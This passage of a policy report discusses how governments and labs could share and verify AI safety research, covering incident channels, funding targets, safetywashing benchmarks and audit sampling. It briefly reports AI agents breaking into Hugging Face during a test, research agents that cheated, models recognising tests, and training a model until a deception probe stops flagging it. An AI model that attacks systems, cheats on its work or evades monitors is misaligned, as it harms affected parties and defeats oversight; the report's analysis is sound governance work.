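Protocols are best suited to cooperation because drafting them mostly means writing down what every side already knows, and requires no access to an AI system. The remaining danger is political, since states and companies have used standards bodies to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception, but they cite Chinese organisations that pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union and then enforced them on foreign companies in China.

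Verification work is almost as safe to share. An inspector who confirms that a data centre used a stated amount of compute doesn't learn how to train a better model. But the inspector may notice how the building is secured, and a partner who helps write the checking software could leave in a flaw and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing this software openly and paying outsiders to find bugs.

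Infrastructure has the worst ratings because it has so many uses. A cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a system for harmful purposes, although a partner would find it harder to hide its progress on shared machines. Sharing software for testing is much less risky. The institutes' first joint test in 2024 used Britain's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Moonshot*.

Sharing evaluations is difficult because the techniques used to draw out a model's abilities may work just as well in a product. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since added the instruction to the system prompt of their reasoning models. Tests related to weapons also require specialist knowledge that governments keep secret.

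These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement, and none of the 16 is higher than "moderate". Bucknall and colleagues also leave the benefits of each area to later research. That is a serious gap for a ministry, since a subject can be safe to discuss simply because it contains little new knowledge, as is partly true of protocols.

Existing rules for universities call for checks on a foreign partner's identity, military links and presence on sanctions lists, but few of them cover what a particular AI technique could do, so they don't settle what to share. American AI safety researchers already work with colleagues in China, which overtook Britain in 2017 as their main foreign source of co-authors.

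### When safety research makes models more capable

The four areas do not include alignment and interpretability, which receive much of the public money for safety research. In alignment especially, safety is hard to separate from capability. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on people's ratings, which made models safer and also improved their performance.

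In Google DeepMind's experiment, debate training likewise both reduced cheating and improved the model's mathematics. A rival laboratory might want the method just to make its models more accurate. Google DeepMind published it anyway, so a government would gain nothing by withholding it from China now. But a public grant may fund the next such method, and the government may then have a say in whether to share it.

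Data filtering is dual-use in another way, because someone with bad intentions could use a filter like the one from EleutherAI and UK AISI to collect texts about biological threats instead of removing them. A probe for deception is easier to share, since it doesn't improve the model, but a developer who has the probe could train a model until the probe no longer flags it.

An export rule that treated all "alignment research" alike would therefore be too strict for probes and too lax for some training methods. A single rule for each area that Bucknall and colleagues did rate would have the same problem, as two examples show.

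### A biology test and a check on training records

Suppose Britain and China consider using the same test to find out whether their models could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Bucknall and colleagues rate the risk of exposing secrets through evaluations as "moderate", but that seems too low for this test. The questions would show which steps specialists find difficult, and the marking scheme would contain the right answers. Even a detailed score sheet could do harm. If a model scores 90% on five stages of the work and 20% on the sixth, anyone who wants a more dangerous model knows what to improve. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a numerical test of a dangerous ability can serve as a target.

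The two countries could still share part of the work. Each could write its own questions, and they could agree on how many attempts a model gets, how to check the graders and what score should trigger extra safeguards. They would then mostly exchange a protocol. The comparison would be weaker, since their questions would differ.

Alternatively, the two governments could put one side's test questions and the other side's model into a sealed computing environment that releases only a score. Early trials suggest that this can keep test data private, but both governments would have to trust the machine, so they would need a way to verify it before running the evaluation.

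Suppose they want a way to check a developer's claim about a model's training data. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between discovering what a model was trained on and confirming or refuting a claim about a dataset that the checker already has. The second task reveals much less. Researchers can also develop the method on a small open model and public texts, without either side revealing secrets to the other, so the "minimal" ratings for capabilities look right.

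The risk rises when inspectors use the method on a commercial model, because its training records would show which data the company chose and in what proportions. Companies guard this information closely. Developing the method jointly needs few precautions, but using it would need a separate agreement about who sees the records. Publishing the code would show a potential cheater how the check works, but two rivals who rely on the same check must both know how it works anyway.

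The following table is one reasonable way to divide up the two cases.

| Item | Widest sensible audience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for running and grading a biology test | Everyone | They can leave out any biology |
| Whether a model passed the agreed danger threshold | Everyone | The public needs to know, and the answer doesn't describe any step |
| Scores for each stage | A few allies | They show which stage still defeats the model |
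| Questions, answers and elicitation prompts | Staff with security clearance at one or two allied institutes | They contain the dangerous knowledge |
| Code for checking training records | Everyone | More people can look for hidden flaws |
| A company's training records | Inspectors, under an agreement | They are commercial secrets |

### What allies share

Britain and Canada first agreed to work together on AI safety in May 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* (2024) refers to deeper links between their institutes. The two countries renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026. It now puts more weight on sharing information about the risks and capabilities of frontier models, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

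The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the announcement. The two governments will develop compatible security standards and share more information, with sensitive reports going through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". Their institutes will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods. Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations are still at the "exploring" stage, and the announcement contains no budget.

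The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which have shared intelligence for decades. Their intelligence channels could be the most useful part of the agreement. Suppose UK AISI finds that a model can break into a type of controller that Canadian power stations use. A public report would alert criminals, and a vague warning would not tell the power companies what to fix. An intelligence channel can carry the full finding to people with clearance, under rules that both countries already follow. The five countries' cyber security agencies had already worked together on AI, issuing a joint warning to business leaders in June 2026. That warning, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, called their exchange of threat information critical to their collective security.

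Such a channel is much less useful for research. A professor in Toronto with a grant from the Alignment Project probably can't read a classified report, and neither can the Japanese or Korean institutes that take part in the Network's joint tests. The word "appropriate" leaves officials to decide what goes through the channel, and if they send too much that way, the people best able to fix a safeguard may never hear that it failed.

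Britain's agreement with Australia, signed in May 2026, is closer to an ordinary scientific partnership. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two institutes will share research findings and information on frontier capabilities, and may exchange staff.

### The American block on UK AISI's access

All these agreements rely on Britain having something new to tell its partners, which depends largely on American companies. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until US authorities had reviewed them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

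The administration wanted to make sure American models were secure before partners received them. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) adds that officials thought the United States should be first to check models from American developers, and that the companies did not object. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, the only particular model known so far to have been affected.

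*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) dates the first report of the block's reversal to Sunday 11 October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the reversal the next day, less than three weeks after the request became public. The restriction may have begun earlier, because Bloomberg had already reported that Anthropic had not shared its latest version of Mythos with UK AISI or explained why. The Telegraph attributed the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, who credited conversations at a summit with King Charles III.

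Reviewing a model at home first is defensible, since sharing an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities is sensitive. But the order of the reviews matters when time is short. If a developer allows four weeks for outside tests and the American review takes three, Britain has one week left. Britain can also test the model after release, but by then the public is using it.

A request was enough to cut off the access, and no published agreement would prevent that from happening again. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when you rely on someone else's technology, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He also wants Britain to develop more of its own technology, which would take years. It would be quicker for Britain to ask Washington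 for a written time limit on American reviews, after which developers would be free to give UK AISI their models. Canada and Australia would benefit too, because their agreements with Britain include access to British test results.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

In the week of the British block, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, although American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

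Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The American fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and an agreement to establish a channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel but said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

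The channel had no start date. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the governments had not specified which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Bucknall and colleagues say any protocol for reporting incidents has to settle these details.

A useful alert could be short. Suppose an American company's agents break into a Chinese bank during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The United States could tell China when the attack began, which internet addresses the agents were using and whom to call, and assure it that no official had ordered the attack. None of this would help China build a better model. The assurance would be hard to make credible, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Logs from the company and a record of honest alerts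 about smaller incidents would make it more believable.

A government also can't report what it doesn't know, and OpenAI itself took about a week to trace the July attack to its own agents. Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. If companies comply, this may help the channel as much as anything the diplomats agree on.

Bessent was more specific in a speech on 10 November, before the next summit. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries.

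Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Xi spoke of working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. They have not defined a major military action either.

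The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details, and that the trip produced more agreements to keep talking than concrete changes. At the summit, Trump had told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He seems willing to accept limits he negotiates with Xi but not ones a larger group of countries would write.

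So far the two governments have kept mostly to protocols, the safest of the four areas, which includes incident reports and best practices. Sharing best practices for testing could become riskier if officials began to discuss how to elicit a model's most harmful behaviour. The United States is prepared to share warnings with China, but it continues to restrict sales of its most advanced chips to the country and has added limits on Chinese access to such chips through data centres abroad.

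### The San Francisco Declaration

Four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to Anews, the declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American supply-chain initiative. It is meant to protect sensitive technologies and the infrastructure behind advanced AI, including energy, transport and digital platforms, and to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers. Working groups will deal with innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

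This agreement covers the protection of technology and includes no stated programme of safety research. It could still affect such research if the security group writes rules on who may receive AI tools or data. Singapore would then be in the most awkward position, because it has signed the declaration and also hosts the conferences at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on research priorities. An explicit exemption for published safety research would avoid the problem with few drawbacks.

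The list of signatories also shows that there is no single group of allies for AI. Six of the Network's ten members signed: Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The first ten signatories included India, Israel and Qatar, which don't belong to the Network, but not Canada, which shares intelligence with three of those six. An official told to "share with allies" therefore has to ask which group of countries that covers.

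### Rivals, allies or everyone

The best argument for cooperating with rivals is that an accident in one country can hurt the other. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, so sharing the designs also protected the United States. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar case to the UN Security Council in September 2026. He proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways for governments to check each other's commitments, and then creating a global alert system.

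Trump counters that the leader has more to lose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", and he put the American lead at a year or more. The nuclear example partly supports him. Early permissive action links were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons, while many AI safeguards are part of how developers train the model. His argument is strong against sharing training methods or elicitation techniques, but weak against sharing incident alerts and verification methods, which would hardly shorten the American lead. That lead also wouldn't protect Americans from an accident with a Chinese model.

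Limiting cooperation to allies lets partners give each other enough detail to act on. A warning that is safe to send to a rival may be too vague to help anyone repair a system. Smaller groups also keep secrets better. If each partner has a 1% chance of leaking a given secret in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five partners (1 − 0.99⁵) and 10% with ten.

But allies can also deny access, as Britain discovered, and they don't control all the models that their own companies use. According to Roytburg, the open model that Hugging Face used when American models refused to help came from China. If that model had a dangerous flaw, allied testers would need a way to tell its Chinese developer. Sharing only with allies can protect the group's secrets, but it can't make China's AI industry safer.

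Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, used the episode to argue for openness before the Security Council, saying the greater danger is that a few companies and countries will control AI. Many poorer countries share this worry. Pakistan warned at the same meeting that measures taken in the name of safety must not become a way to deny countries technology. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries. Xi has promoted open-source AI to the same audience. Publication also helps expose mistakes.

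The obvious objection to openness is that nobody can take back a published result. A country can stop sending reports to an ally that leaks them, but published instructions for getting round a safeguard will stay online. Delangue's own example concerns access to models and doesn't show that testers should publish every attack they find. Commercial interests also affect both sides. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed ones and could more easily afford the tests and checks they recommend. For most safety research, openness is still the better starting point, because secrecy has drawbacks even when it prevents no harm.

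### Deciding about a particular result

An institute could use the following procedure for any result that it is unsure about.

1. Divide the result into parts, such as the method, the code, the test questions, the scores and the records of what the model did. Decide on each part separately.
2. Ask what a recipient could do with the part that it can't do already. If the answer is "train a better model", estimate whether the rival would gain more than the country that shares it.
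3. Look for other people's secrets, such as a company's training data or the weak points of a power grid, and ask their owners.
4. Check whether sharing would give anyone access to a computer system or an unreleased model. If so, use an isolated machine or share only the output.
5. Name the people who could prevent harm if they had the part, and estimate how much delay would cost them.
6. Choose the widest audience for which the benefit outweighs the risk, starting with the public and narrowing from there.
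7. Record who decided and why, and set a date for reviewing anything withheld.

Information that is safe to give a rival government is usually safe to publish, since a rival has more means to misuse it than most readers do. The main exception is a warning about a flaw that criminals could exploit before the rival fixes it.

Suppose UK AISI discovers a prompt that makes three models help with hacking: an American one and a Chinese one that only their developers host, and a Chinese open-weight one. The institute should immediately give the exact prompt to all the developers, including the Chinese ones, so they can repair their models. Five Eyes agencies should get it too if they have reason to expect attacks. The institute can tell the public right away that the weakness exists, and explain how it found the weakness after the two hosted models are safe. It should keep the exact prompt private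 for longer, because people who have already downloaded the open-weight model can keep using the old version. It could review that decision every six months and publish the prompt once models that anyone can download are just as good at hacking without it.

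## Checking that partners do the research they promised

Suppose five governments agree to spend £10 million a year each on AI safety research, and a year later all five report that they have kept their word. Anyone who wants to verify this has to answer four questions, which discussions of a shared research agenda tend to run together:

- Did the partner spend the money, staff time and compute?
- Was the work safety research, or capability research under that name?
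- Are the findings true?
- Did anyone put the resulting safeguards to use?

Whether a country funded the research it promised, whether the research worked, and whether its companies use the results are separate questions. A country may spend all the money on honest research that produces nothing useful, or develop an excellent safeguard that its own companies ignore. An accountant can trace the money but can't tell whether a probe detects deception by an AI model.

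### The call for one third

In 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed that developers spend one third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety, a target specific enough to try these questions on. It also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) made a similar appeal to large technology companies and public funders, citing estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

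The two calls cover different research. Bengio and colleagues include oversight, robustness, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, defences against AI-enabled attacks, and work on bias and ethical use. A grant to reduce racial bias in hiring software would count towards their one-third target, but might not count as "AI safety" under the Dialogues' statement. A law professor's study of AI treaties would help a government meet the Dialogues' target, but not Bengio and colleagues', because their list covers only technical work.

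Bengio and colleagues describe a third of the budget for safety as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities. That is true only if another third goes to something else, such as product design. If capability research takes all the rest, it gets twice as much as safety.

A share of the budget measures effort. At the Dialogues' meeting, Bengio also asked developers to show that their approach is safe before training and deploying a system, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. A developer could meet either demand without meeting the other.

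### Did the partner spend the money?

A partner can ask for grant agreements, bank transfers, payrolls, timesheets and computing bills. State auditors already collect most of these. The records reveal an inspected government's salaries and suppliers but little of its science. A company has more to lose, because its computing bills may show when it is training a new model.

Accurate records can still mislead readers about how much research a partner has added. A country that already spent £8 million a year on safety research can report £10 million when it has added only £2 million. Compute is also easy to move between projects. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool". If a public grant pays for experiments that a company would have run anyway, the company can use the chips this frees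 up to train a larger model. An agreement should therefore record what each partner spent in the year before it joined.

A company can also raise safety's share of its R&D spending to a third by shrinking the reported total. Suppose it spends $9 billion on AI R&D, including $1 billion on safety, a share of 11%. If it renames $6 billion of model training "product development", its R&D budget falls to $3 billion and safety makes up a third of it. Outside estimates help expose this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group estimates the compute that five large developers use for R&D and for inference (running finished models), including compute they rent from others. Such an estimate can show that a company's stated total is far too low, but not which experiments the chips ran.

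A pledge of a fixed share of a developer's current compute can also become a smaller share of its total as that total grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent systems over four years. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a fifth of today's stock will be 1.25% of the stock in two years (0.20 ÷ 2⁴). OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the research in 2024 without publishing how much of the pledged compute the team had received.

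### Was it safety research?

Anthropic has published something close to the figure needed to check the one-third call. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, safety work took about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute during one week in July 2026, and about 12% of the compute for R&D done by AI itself. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

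News coverage soon changed the meaning of the figures. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". But the percentages refer to R&D compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Monitoring is also different from research, since running a safeguard doesn't necessarily produce new knowledge.

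Whether monitoring counts as safety research could decide whether a company meets its target. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports how much compute is used by the checks OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack. If a company uses 20 chip-hours of monitoring for every 100 of research and counts the monitoring as safety research, its safety share is already 17% (20 ÷ 120), half of what a one-third target requires. The monitoring may well protect people better than another paper would, so partners could reasonably ask for monitoring and safety research as separate promises.

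*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer that uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for classifiers that look for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. The table shows how the developer's safety share depends on what it counts as safety.

| What the company counts as safety research | Calculation | Share of R&D |
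|---|---|---|
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4 ÷ 68 | 6% |
| Also the misuse classifiers | 8 ÷ 72 | 11% |
| Also a quarter of the capability research, such as training on people's ratings and reducing factual errors | 24 ÷ 72 | 33% |

The company would reach a third without changing any of its experiments. It wouldn't have to lie, since training on people's ratings did make models safer.

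### What safety benchmarks measure

Results might settle the argument if safety research raised safety scores more than general progress does. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing benchmarks can show this difference. They use the word in the title to mean presenting general progress as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put the scores on a common scale and looked for the weighted combination on which the models differed most, a method called principal component analysis. This one combination accounted for 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Without ties, the formula for this (Spearman's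 correlation) is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100% and opposite rankings give −100%. If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the top two, the correlation is 80%.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts | 88.8% |
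| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It makes decisions without discriminating | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It does not fall back on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

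For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The first four benchmarks in the table are therefore hardly distinguishable from tests of ability, and a developer could raise all four scores by training a bigger model. TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 83.1% with training compute. Measuring sycophancy is more useful to an inspector, because more capable models tended to flatter users more. If a developer's new model is both more capable and less sycophantic, the developer has probably worked specifically on reducing sycophancy.

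A partner could ask for a safety score together with its correlation with capability, which Ren and colleagues want every new benchmark to report. The inspected party would have little extra to disclose, since many scores are already public. But the correlation describes differences between models and is much weaker evidence about a particular method. The Brier score, one measure of how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, but it may still be a good way to compare two methods on the same model.

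Ren and colleagues also criticize scalable oversight too harshly. They correctly point out that its experiments often use question sets, such as QuALITY, that measure ability. But a debate experiment can use those questions to measure how much better a weak judge does with help than without it. Their criticism is fair when a paper reports only that the debaters became more accurate. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

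Since 2024 it has become clearer that some models recognise when they are being tested, which is another reason to distrust a good score. People who want to regulate the pace of AI development have meanwhile concentrated on classifying the work itself. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies rename their projects. They admit that the boundaries are too fuzzy for an exact definition, so they prefer to count doubtful cases as capability research. Dean and Larsen also count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it makes them safer too.

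This strict rule suits a limit on capability research. Applied to the one-third call, it would give a developer no credit for Google DeepMind's debate training, which served both safety and capability. It would also discourage the safety methods that companies are most willing to adopt because they also improve the product. A fairer report would list safety, capability and mixed work separately. A company could then state that its safety share is 6% on the strict definition and 25% if mixed work counts, so readers could see how much of the claim depends on how mixed work is classified.

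Inspectors would still need to read about individual projects. Dean and Larsen suggest that each company regularly publish descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses. If a tenth of that compute went to mislabelled work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Someone would then have to recognise it from the company's own description. Competitors could also learn from the descriptions what the company is working on.

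Dean and Larsen think that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, that would be accurate enough to enforce a limit on capability research, but not to check safety research, which takes only 4% of compute in their example.

### Are the findings true?

If a partner reports that two years of work on probes produced nothing, its scientists may have tested a bad idea well, or they may have done very little. To tell the difference, an inspector needs records made during the work, such as code, experiment logs and abandoned drafts. Because even honest research can fail, partners should promise to carry out studies rather than to make discoveries.

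A team can make a useless method look effective without inventing any data, by running many tests and publishing only one that succeeds. If it runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false success, at least one will succeed about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Registering a study plan in advance, as in drug trials, makes it harder to report one test and leave out 19 others, because readers can compare the results with the plan. Plans are less suitable for exploratory work, where scientists don't yet know what to measure. They also reveal ideas early, which may be too great a drawback when the partners are rivals.

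Each side can commit to a research plan without revealing it by publishing only a cryptographic *hash*, a short string of characters computed from the file. If anyone changes a word of the plan, the hash no longer matches. When the study is finished, the researchers publish the plan and everyone can check it against the hash. A dishonest team could register 20 plans and reveal only the successful one, so the agreement must require teams to publish every plan by a fixed date.

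Registration does not protect against invented data. To catch it, another team has to repeat the study, and the original researchers must hand over their code and data and answer questions, perhaps for weeks. Repeating a study of probes on an open-weight model costs little, but a study that involved training a frontier model may be impossible for anyone outside the company that ran it to repeat. Theoretical work is the easiest to check, because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion.

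A failed replication does not prove fraud, because small differences in set-up can change a result, as the institutes' first joint test showed. Partners should exchange code and records before making accusations.

AI agents like those that did alignment research at Anthropic are cheap enough for a funder to have them rerun the code behind every small study it pays for. But some of the agents at Anthropic cheated, so a person would have to check the agents' work, especially if their report could embarrass another government.

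### Did anyone use the safeguards?

The call to spend a third of budgets on safety research doesn't address whether anyone uses the results. A developer could meet it and still release a model without any of the resulting safeguards. A government is in an even weaker position, because it can promise to fund research but can't promise that companies will adopt the results unless it passes a law.

Companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the protections they will apply as their models become more capable. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes research on how independent reviewers could check whether developers follow their frameworks. Reviewers could ask for system settings, incident records and access to test the safeguards. This is the riskiest evidence for a developer to share, because a criminal who learns what a monitor misses can avoid detection.

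A safeguard may also be on during an inspection and off at other times, or apply to the public product but not to the company's own experiments. OpenAI's classifiers were off during the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Statistics on safeguards are easy to misread. Business Today reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026, and that its monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. This low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. Inspectors could find out by planting 100 harmless imitations of forbidden actions without telling the operators when. The low rate would be reassuring if the monitor blocked 90 of them, but not if it blocked only 20.

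### How many projects to check

Nobody can afford to investigate every project thoroughly, so auditors take a sample. Imagine a fund with 60 projects, as many as the Alignment Project supports, of which 6 are not what they claim. The auditors choose 12 at random, and they recognise every false project they examine. The chance that all 12 are genuine is:

(54/60) × (53/59) × … × (43/49) ≈ 0.25

They will therefore find at least one false project about 75% of the time. If only one of the 60 is false, the chance drops to 20% (12/60). For a 95% chance, they would need to check 23 projects in the first case and 57 in the second.

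Auditors sometimes fail to recognise a false project when they examine it. If they recognise one only half of the time, their chance of catching at least one of the six falls from 75% to about 48%, so more careful audits may be more useful than additional ones. A clean result also does not rule out a large number of false projects. Even if 11 of the 60 were false, a random sample of 12 would contain none of them about 7% of the time.

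A false project matters more if it is large. If 60 projects share £27 million and auditors select 12 with probability proportional to funding, a £1 million project has a 44% chance of selection (12 × 1/27), compared with 20% if all projects were equally likely to be selected. A £50,000 project has only a 2% chance, so a few places in the sample should go to small grants.

The sample must be drawn from a complete list of projects, and the partner must not know in advance which ones will be chosen. Rivals may suspect each other of fixing the draw. To prevent this, each side can choose a secret number and publish its hash. Both sides then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the sample, so neither can control the outcome alone.

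### Which checks suit allies and which suit rivals

| Instrument | What it checks best | Main weakness | Between allies | Between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant audit | Spending | Accurate accounts can hide relabelled work | Yes, through state auditors | Only for programmes that are already public |
| Registered study plan | Truth of the findings | Does not detect invented data | Yes | Yes, with hashes |
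| Independent replication | Truth of the findings | Can be expensive or need a frontier model | Yes | Yes, for published work on open models |
| Exchanged staff | Whether the work is real safety research | Visitors see what their hosts show them | Yes, probably the best value | Mainly between universities |
| Embedded evaluators | Spending, labels and use | Depend on the host for access | Yes, if a contract or law protects their access | Only if both sides trust the evaluators |

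Staff exchanges help partners check each other's work because it is hard to fake a research team for long. A visitor who spends six months in a laboratory will learn what her colleagues work on, even if their grant report describes it differently. She can also tell whether a project failed despite real effort or was neglected. But she may come to like her hosts too much to report them, and they have to let her see unpublished work. Britain and Canada are only exploring staff exchanges. They could start with two people in each direction, which would cost very little.

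Companies are moving towards embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how compute is divided. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls for all frontier companies to report regularly how they use their compute and for outside auditors to check the reports.

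Dean and Larsen expect that a legal duty to report would make chief executives and boards check their own figures much more carefully, since a false statement could get them into trouble. They also warn that staff might mislead their own managers, so evaluators should be able to interview employees in private, and the law should protect those who speak up. Such interviews and protections work less well in a country where criticising a favoured company is dangerous.

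American and Chinese developers will not give office space to officials from the other country. The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues discuss, suggests how rivals can still inspect each other. It let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with certified sensors of limited resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own, so both sides knew in advance how much an inspector would be able to see.

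A similar check on research might use software that both sides had examined and reveal only how many chip-hours went to each category. Bucknall and colleagues see scope for joint work on "verifiable audits", whose results others can confirm, but the methods are still at an early stage. Auditors from a third country could do some of the checking sooner. Singapore is an obvious candidate, though China may object because Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. Such arrangements also last only as long as both sides want them. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

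### When publication is enough

Checking published research does not seem to require inspectors or access to secrets, because anyone can read a paper, rerun its code and say publicly if it is wrong. Many people will check an important result because they want to use it.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, suggests a rule that doesn't depend on regulators separating safety research from capability research. The group expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and thinks that companies understand the difference better than any regulator will. Developers would have to use a minimum share of their compute for research that they publish. A company that did capability research with this compute would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mostly check whether the company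 had published the work. The share could start at about 5%, low enough to do no great harm if all of it went to capabilities, and rise to perhaps 25% if the results were good.

This solution relies on companies wanting to keep their capability research secret, but several Chinese developers already release their models' weights and publish many of their methods. Publication is part of their business, so it is weak evidence that a project was meant to improve safety. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* supports openness about all research as part of an American-Chinese agreement. That would remove the need to separate safety research from capability research, but the leading country would have to give up most of its lead.

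Publication can also make the research worse. The AI Futures Project concedes that a company may keep its best code out of safety experiments if the code would become public. It would allow exceptions to publication, for instance for code that reveals a model's design, and let auditors with access to the full records decide on others. But the public can't check what is withheld, and results about biological weapons would need many exceptions.

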